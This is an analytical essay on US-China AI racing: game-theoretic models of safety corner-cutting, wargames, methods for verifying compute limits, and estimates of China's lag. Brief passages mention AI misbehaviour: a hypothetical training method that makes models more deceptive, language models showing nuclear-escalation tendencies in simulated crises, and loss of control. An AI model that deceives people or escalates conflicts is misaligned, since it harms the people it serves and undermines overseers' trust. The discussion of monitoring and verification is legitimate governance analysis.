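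*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), also from RAND, compares states' strategies under different beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive.

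Roussel and colleagues believe governments' fear is rising, citing the open letters of 2023, Britain's AI safety summit that year and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. The American institute has since dropped "safety" from its name and has a budget of only $10 million, as Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution. The *Qiushi* article and Trump's talk of joint guardrails in November 2026 fit their prediction better, but neither government has acted as if it put C anywhere near 9.

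### How rivals decide how careful to be

Developers decide whether to race and also how much care to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of the second decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended it.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

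A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4, team B has 1.0, and both know these numbers. If both took full precautions, A would win by 0.4 to 0. But B could win by cutting its safety to 0.5, which would raise its score to 0.5 and bring an even chance of disaster. A can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety first. At full enmity, B gains nothing from A's success and would cut its safety to zero, so A can be sure of staying ahead only if it lowers its own safety to 0.4. A still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, A can stop at a safety level of 0.8, because B now gets something from A's success and won't risk losing it. In general,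 the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This explains why Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if the teams know neither team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both.

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cutting corners sacrifices safety for a very uncertain gain. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable team cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

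Halving the enmity reduces the 33% to about 19% and the 42% to about 23%. With five teams instead of two, the risk under full information and full enmity rises to 67%. The five-team result matters because the AI race has more than two competitors. Ferguson counts two races, one between the superpowers and another among roughly five companies. He thinks easing the first would also reduce the pressure on American companies.

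Teams in the model cannot choose to leave AI unbuilt, so it can show only how carelessly they would race. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, although luck plays a part in real research.

### When the leader might lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A number called decisiveness sets how reliably a lead in performance results in a win. A half-point lead gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 6. If decisiveness is infinite, the leader always wins, as in the older model.

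In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a country has little reason to cut corners on safety when doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Countries that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. This knowledge adds danger only in very decisive races. In one set of simulations with high enmity, open information was safer than secrecy until decisiveness reached about 6.

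Risk also rises when carelessness by either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This is probably true of AI, since a laboratory in second place still trains and runs powerful systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. American officials couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, showed the opposite danger, because the Soviet lead was real, visible and small, and the Americans sped up to close it.

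The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is also more about how many weapons each side built than how carefully it built them. Still, it shows how an open declaration can provoke a rival even when the country making it has very little to back it up.

Nobody knows how much winning the race to AGI would matter. If AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and knowing that a rival was close would be dangerous. If progress stays gradual, openness about it should make both countries calmer.

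A wide gap isn't always safe either. In work summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues found that a larger gap increases the danger between bitter enemies. But in the later *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a follower avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the follower isn't very capable.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

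In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who holds the beliefs behind the American case for a race should be afraid to race. They accept those beliefs for the sake of argument, namely that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

Their first reason is the risk of war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a strong motive to attack the data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might think it could win, which would require a race so close that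 the United States had no time to spare for safety.

The United States loses its lead if China can steal its models, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The second reason is loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. It would also have to improve very suddenly to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control.

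Their third reason is that the company or officials in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Even if the United States won the race, it might lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

The argument about war seems the strongest of these because it follows almost directly from what supporters of racing say they believe. It is less persuasive to someone who expects a large but not overwhelming advantage, since that person has less reason to fear a preemptive attack and can still want to be first. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a general technological lead, so their argument doesn't apply to much ordinary competition.

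Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate others, because it might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could steal or sabotage its models before it got there.

The argument moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt in three steps. If both countries race, the risks of a race reduce the payoff from 2 to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5.

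After the first two steps, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. The conclusion therefore depends on the final step, which people who favour racing are unlikely to accept because they doubt that cooperation with China would deliver much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have a stronger case if, like Roussel and colleagues, they also counted the risk of losing control for a country that races alone, because a country can lose control of its AI whether or not others are racing.

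### Can talk of a race create one?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the evidence on investment showed China to be racing to AGI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. He also argued that describing China as racing creates mistrust and so destroys opportunities to cooperate.

In a stag hunt, two countries could easily start racing because of what each hears about the other. If American officials keep saying that China is racing, American voters and legislators will think Chinese restraint less likely. If those officials add that the United States must win, Chinese planners will think American restraint less likely. Both countries may then start racing, and each will find its suspicions confirmed. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb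 seriously, later said he would have done nothing to promote it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The idea that China is racing has influenced American policy. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $125 million from backers including the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, argues that AI rules would help China reach "global AI superiority". In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models. According to Ferguson, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wouldn't risk the lead. In June he signed a weaker order, which asks some companies to submit powerful models to a voluntary review 30 days before release.

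There is less evidence that American talk has made China speed up. Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons to pursue AGI, and export controls on chips probably affect Beijing's plans more than speeches do. The claim that there is no race is also dated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was none because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. By June 2026, Ferguson described the competition between the superpowers as barely controlled. He uses "race" more loosely than they do, but their evidence comes from an earlier, calmer period.

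Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds even if the race is partly real, as long as people exaggerate it and a rival reacts to the exaggeration. American companies would probably keep competing with one another if China stopped tomorrow, so blaming China for all of their speed misleads the US government about what it could change.

### Why a state might race anyway

A state can accept all this game-theoretic reasoning and still race if it expects a decisive advantage or doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Suppose it also thinks that Chinese domination or a Chinese loss of control would be as disastrous as an American loss of control. A government that thinks only of its own survival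 will then build superintelligence. It would need to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back before it stopped.

An agreement could reduce the 20%, but it would have to cut the figure by more than half and convince a suspicious government that the reduction is real.

Restraint can also fail when only one country doubts the danger. If we set the harm from a catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model at 1 for one country and 3 for an equally capable rival, the less worried country races whatever the other does. The more worried country knows this and races too, because it gets −0.03 by racing and −0.19 by pausing. It could have paused if its rival had been equally worried. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, though this may be the most realistic case. Trump calls AI almost entirely good, and Gao Wen doesn't want vague worries to hold up development. If either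 man's view guides his country's policy, greater worry in the other country would not be enough to prevent a race.

Supporters of restraint mostly answer by proposing ways to change the incentives countries face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since a country can influence its rival through agreements or, more dangerously, threats of sabotage. *The IAEA Solution*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances, both do better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.

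Better defences can also make restraint easier, even if they do nothing to slow AI, because a country then loses less if it alone holds back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. Suppose such defences raise the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt above from 0 to 0.5. For restraint to be worthwhile, A would then need only a one-in-five chance that B will hold back, instead of one in three.

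### What players do in wargames

Game theorists decide in advance what their players want, whereas people in a wargame have to work it out under pressure and may do things that a two-by-two payoff table doesn't allow. In the wargame *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) analyses the wargame, drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

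Katzke and Futerman describe a recurring pattern in which the runners-up ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a country falling behind would probably feel justified in attacking because, without a treaty protecting its independence, it could see the leader's use of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence. A country that can't win may therefore attack, which is worse than racing, and this supports Katzke and Futerman's warning about war. It also implies that a treaty promising the loser its autonomy might remove some of the motive to attack, even if it didn't slow the leader.

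But the 43 games are limited evidence about how a real race would go. Whoever designs the game decides how powerful the AI becomes and how quickly, so if the rules give the winner overwhelming power, attacks by the losers are little evidence of whether real AI would bring such power. The players also know that nobody will die. They don't have to face an election, reassure the markets or persuade a general to obey, and they have hours to make decisions that real governments might debate for months. The games can reveal moves that planners have overlooked, such as a strike by a desperate runner-up, but not how likely those moves are. Comparing groups that play with a treaty to groups that play without one would give stronger evidence than a pattern in the facilitators' recollections.

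Language models have also taken part in simulated crises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who found that the models of the time had worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation. That is a reason not to let such systems advise a government in a crisis, but it is very weak evidence of how Xi or Trump would respond to a rival's AGI programme.

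## Can a rival's compliance be checked?

A government that would pause only if its rival did too needs good evidence that the rival is holding back. Verification, meaning the ways one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, might give Washington and Beijing that evidence, but promises won't.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They plan for the hardest case, a state that possesses its own chips and will spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want checks that make a violation at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long. They also assume worldwide political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under these assumptions, they think governments could verify many agreements even if they needed them very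 soon. But most of the methods still needed years of development, so governments would have to let inspectors in instead.

### Counting the chips

Under a verification scheme, each country would first declare which data centres hold its AI chips and how many each holds, and would keep a registry of every sale and move. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year, since it needs no new technology. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Someone could move the chips between visits, so the inspectors might also have to leave cameras behind and control who enters and leaves, as parties to nuclear treaties have done. All this would be easier if companies moved their chips into a few large sites, which they could do without giving up ownership.

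The registry reveals when a country moves chips it has declared, but not when it has left chips off the list. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone kept central records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, a unit that counts other chips by how many H100s would do the same work. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. If Beijing declared 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, an American analyst could conclude that the list was complete using the low estimate, or that more than half were missing using the median.

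New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. They could also track the lithography machines that these plants depend on, and Scher and Thiergart think tracking them would probably prevent secret chip production for years. These checks need no new technology, but they do require American inspectors in Chinese chip plants and Chinese inspectors in American ones, and neither government has agreed to anything like this.

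Chips could also report their own location. A chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can have a machine elsewhere answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. In late 2024 they expected a secure version to take at least two years. They thought a separate guard processor, sealed in with an existing chip, might be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Either version would show the other side only roughly where a chip is, without requiring anyone to let inspectors in.

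### What are the declared chips doing?

A chip can be at its registered location and still be training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose that the data centre log every job, the verifier check parts of the log, and the operator then show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation. The accounting has to be very thorough. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, leaving 1% of chip time unexplained is equivalent to having 100 chips work all year on something unknown.

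Operators won't hand over the log itself because it contains business secrets and customers' data. The method engineers were working on most in 2026 is meant to get around this with network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the traffic changes. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from the fingerprint, so the auditor can store the fingerprints while the operator keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some records at random and demands the originals. If the operator has altered them, they won't match the stored fingerprints.

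That proves the records are genuine, but someone still has to examine them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining them on computers with no outside connection, which can rerun the job and compare the results. The auditor needs to check only a small sample. If 1% of the records are false, 100 random checks will find at least one false record 63% of the time, and 500 will do so more than 99% of the time.

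Sampling works only on traffic that crosses a tap, though. A secret job could run for months inside the cluster, and someone could then carry the results out on a disk. Designers therefore want to wipe the chips' memory at intervals so that hidden work can't build up. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack, and more than 100 terabytes of storage remained unwiped. Keeping the drives outside the rack might solve the problem of unwiped storage.

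Amodo is also building a pilot of the whole method, with taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to the firm's own account in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. This is the nearest thing to a field test so far, but a rack in a friendly laboratory is very different from a hostile state's data centre. Amodo has graded the 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and found only four in active development, according to the developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of one kind of tap.

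A cruder check would limit the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the huge volume of data that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and engineers could probably adapt existing equipment with minor modifications. The limit would not stop a training run small enough for one group. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about using power consumption to distinguish training from other work, since a determined operator could disguise it.

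Even a perfect record of a computation may not reveal its purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a company could pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research, and that visiting officials would lack the expertise to notice. Governments might test the finished model instead, but they would have to be sure that the developer had given them the right model and that the tests measured the right things. Secure areas on chips could help confirm the model's identity, but the science of testing models is still too immature to guarantee that the tests are valid.

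### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can prove that a country has cheated by finding one hidden data centre, but they can't prove that none exists, however many inspections find nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement.

Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines, and analysts can look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid. Governments can already do both without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart think such a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. For smaller sites, they would rather track the chips themselves. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and from a distance an AI chip looks like any other computer part. Unlike uranium, it emits no radiation. A cheating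 state could also split the work among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, because developers are getting better at training one model across many places.

People may be the best source of evidence about a covert project, since it needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can test almost any claim, from the number of chips a factory made to what a research team is working on. These methods already exist, but they would probably work unevenly, because a Chinese engineer who talked to foreign inspectors would risk much more than an American engineer who talked to a newspaper. An agreement could offer witnesses private interviews and a safe way out of the country, if both governments accepted that.

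### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project combined most of these methods in Plan A, the most detailed scheme yet for the United States and China. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story and as a recommendation, not a forecast. The project puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Semafor said the story read a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

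In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. In 2028 or 2029, an American president decides that AI is slipping out of control and proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Frontier development pauses while the two countries set up their checks. It resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, by the same amount. Existing companies still do the training.

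In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work in guarded data centres on making more powerful ones safe, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, governments give trusted AI the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows. If it hasn't, the pause can continue.

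This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors otherwise expect. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs. The rest live on a dividend from AI profits.

Under Plan A, checking begins with chips. Both countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan himself, reports the plan's estimate that 98.5% of existing chips can be found this way. He calls controlling the supply of new chips easy and considers finding the existing ones only slightly harder. That seems too confident. The search depends on sales records, which smugglers falsify,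 and Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million chips.

Each country would regulate its own companies, but research data centres would publish their activity, including designs and training methods, for everyone to see. The plan's term for this is total research transparency. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly visits by auditors because a company could do a lot between visits. Rival companies and foreign governments would be looking for violations in the published logs, and would have strong reasons to report any they found.

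The authors estimate that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. The first installation would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are roughly right, money isn't the obstacle, at least at first.

Under the plan, both countries keep building data centres during the deal, so if it collapsed they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 and, with the chips it had added by 2033, might be only a month away. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new computing power. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. The United States could also, or instead, build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the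 other side could seize them without firing missiles at a city. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck the chips before the other side took them, which would have the same result. If Canada refused, he says, some other country would want the money and the influence.

The researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that threatening to destroy a rival's chips is a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. A country that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own chips, and by then its economy would depend on them. A rival might therefore cheat, betting that the country would tolerate it. Kokotajlo accepts that the damage would be enormous and wants it to be, so that no government destroys data centres in a dispute over tariffs. He also admits that a government might let a rival go ahead because it wrongly believed things would probably turn out fine. Davidson's alternative is to ban new data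 centres and let algorithms improve, which would leave no stockpile of chips for a sudden sprint. Kokotajlo calls that reasonable, but prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips and can't make people forget an algorithm.

The team also worked out how China might cheat. In their story, the Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. According to Alexander, they calculate that hidden chips on the scale of the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. They think the other side would very likely detect a project of this size, and they would be more confident by 2040, when they expect working lie detectors and better monitoring. The team disagreed about covert projects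 while writing and remains quite uncertain.

### How many hidden chips would a cheat need?

Take the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip gets through roughly 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year, and 80 chips can match the capped run. The same arithmetic gives the figures for larger runs, with 1.4 kilowatts of electricity for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling:

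| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 110 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ | 800,000 | 1,100 megawatts |

Eighty chips fit in ten servers and use about as much electricity as 90 American homes, too little to be detected by satellite. If the project spread the chips over several sites and ran them at only 10% utilization, it would need 320, which is still very few. One of the slow-cabled groups of 128 chips could also exceed the cap within a year, so that check suits an agreement with a much higher limit.

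A rival that cheats gains little unless it goes far beyond the cap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors missed 1.5% of that, about 40,000 chips, a secret project could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, which is 500 times the cap and enough to train DeepSeek-R1 more than 120 times. Finding 98.5% of the chips is therefore far from enough to enforce a cap this low. This makes the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips look less extreme, since 16 chips would need five years to reach the cap.

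The same hidden cluster matters much less under Plan A, because the declared projects keep most of their computing power. About half of the 200 million chips in the story do AI research, which is 200 for every chip under the power station. The secret project would therefore need a year to do what the declared projects could do in two days. The danger depends less on how many chips a cheat has hidden than on how much AI research everyone else is still allowed to do. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips might bring a real strategic advantage during a full shutdown, but wouldn't under Plan A.

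These calculations cover a single training run. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for running the AI systems that do its research, so matching one model is much easier than matching a research programme. Hidden chips also wear out, and a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. But algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the work of 80,000 chips would take fewer than 9,000 two years later.

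### Cheating to slow the other side

A government might sign in bad faith even if it expected little from its own secret project, because the agreement would hold its rival back. In the discussion of the Plan A announcement, one commenter argued that a state can always gain power by going somewhat beyond the agreed ceiling, wherever it is set. The commenter thought fear of AI would only lead both states to agree on a lower ceiling and then cheat on that. Another replied that countries sometimes honour commitments against their narrow interest. They do, but a suspicious government would be unlikely to rely on that.

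Plan A has a better answer, which is to keep the declared projects advancing so that the parties can adjust their speed to stay ahead of whatever a hidden project might have achieved. A cheat then gains much less from slowing its rival, because the rival is still making progress. But each time the parties speed up to guard against a cheat, they lose some of the time for safety research that the agreement was meant to provide. Suspicion alone could make them speed up, so a false report of a hidden site might do nearly as much damage as a true one.

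Kokotajlo also replies to people who think a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years. If they are right, he says, the giant data centres that companies run today could get there in a few months, so the present situation is even more frightening than cheating on an agreement would be. He's right that anyone who fears a small hidden cluster should also fear the data centres. But this is a reason to want an agreement, and it doesn't make one easier to verify, because if small clusters really are that powerful, the checks fail when they are most needed.

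### Ideas, small experiments and talk

When an advance in AI is an idea, inspectors have nothing to count. A better training method may begin with a conversation or a few lines of code, and an early test might need 10²¹ operations, which one H100 chip can do in a month. No wiretap or satellite would distinguish that test from any other use of a computer. Interviews and whistleblowers are about the only tools left, and the Soviet bioweapons programme, which continued in secret after Moscow signed a ban, suggests that a state can keep its scientists quiet for a long time.

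How much this matters depends on how much progress researchers can make without many chips. One participant in the Plan A discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is roughly right, researchers with only a few servers could not test which of their ideas work in a large model. Another participant thought that the research community would probably find a way to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on data centres would then be useless. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish and teach, as the US government has long done for military radar, and to station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

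A third participant pointed out that this would create a new problem. Both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could run it in secret. The agreement would last only if both feared the result enough to hold back even when nobody could catch them.

Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes companies publish their methods. It predicts that this will slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for an advance that its competitors will get for free. But openness might instead speed up discovery, because researchers like to publish and a company that lets them can attract better ones. One of the plan's authors largely conceded this on a podcast, according to a participant, and said that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress.

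Regulators may not be able to check compliance. A critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new set of training data. Its model seems slightly cleverer, though the usual tests don't show it. By the time American officials get answers to their questions, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, researchers find signs that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a technical score. The critic thought governments could slow progress this way by a factor of two at most, and had more trust in their ability to control chips and factories.

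### What inspectors learn besides

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare when both sides could save the cost of an arms race. Their answer is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the knowledge to attack or overtake it. Sometimes a level of inspection meets both conditions. When none does, the states will keep arming even if both would prefer a deal they could trust. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after 1991.

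Compliance with limits on AI research seems hard to check. An inspector who watches closely enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how a company trains its permitted models, and a rival could use that knowledge immediately. Counting missiles, by contrast, doesn't teach an inspector how to build better ones. Military and intelligence agencies also use AI, and they would be very unlikely to let a foreign auditor read what they ask it.

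The fingerprints and sealed computers described above are meant to ease this conflict by showing the auditor hashes and a verdict, but not the model or the customers' data. Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved, though they doubt that existing versions would keep out a capable state. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better still, because they prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use them to show that a computation obeyed the rules without letting anyone rerun it. For large AI models, however, they still multiply the amount of computing many times over.

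Each side would also have to trust the equipment, since a tap built by a rival might contain a hidden way to copy everything. Some of the 2026 designs address this by keeping the security-critical parts very simple, so that each country can build or check its own, and by leaving the heavy computing to machines that neither side has to trust. Nobody has tested this approach against a state that spends billions on breaking it, so it is unknown whether it would work.

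Plan A avoids part of the dilemma by making the secrets public. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, supports this because outsiders could learn which kinds of research are frightening and developers could stop doing them. But American companies would have to publish much of what keeps them ahead. Kokotajlo thinks they would lose less than they suppose, since he assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all of them. Even if he is right, publishing their logs would still help a rival, because stealing a method takes time and the thief may misunderstand it. Governments also couldn't take back the published information if the deal fell apart a year later.

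Hashes can't hide a data centre's location either. Inspectors have to know the address, and the site would be a target in a war. Plan A deliberately exposes the new data centres so that each country can destroy the other's. Military officers who are used to protecting such sites would probably be hard to persuade.

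## How long can a country hold back before its rival catches up?

Discovering a secret project helps only if there is still time to respond, which depends largely on how far behind the rival started. The size of the lead also limits how long a country can slow down alone. In 2026 most estimates of the American lead over China fell between four and nine months, though some well-known publications reported that it had almost disappeared.

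### How far behind is China?

The usual measure of a country's lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models, and concluded that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them private, and the gap was largest on the private ones, according to the Russian-language site Takoe Kino. On one test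 of hacking skill, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro about 32%. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%.

Chinese companies may be tuning their models to the public tests, which are easier to train for than private ones. But CAISI may also have chosen tasks that suit American models, and outsiders can't rerun the private tests to check. Developers' exaggeration of their own scores explains less than one might expect. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares those scores with verified ones and finds that developers overstate their results by about five percentage points, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

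Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap closing, while its American counterpart, which tested the same DeepSeek model, found it widening. In July 2026 the British institute judged DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to frontier models released four to seven months earlier, and put the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A third measure, the Artificial Analysis index, showed the gap holding fairly steady. The two institutes also jointly tested whether Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government that fears cyberattacks may care more about that ability than about any general index.

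Reports that the gap has closed mostly use percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. Converting a percentage into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores bunch together when models approach the top of a test. Estimates also depend heavily on the method, with SPAR's ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%.

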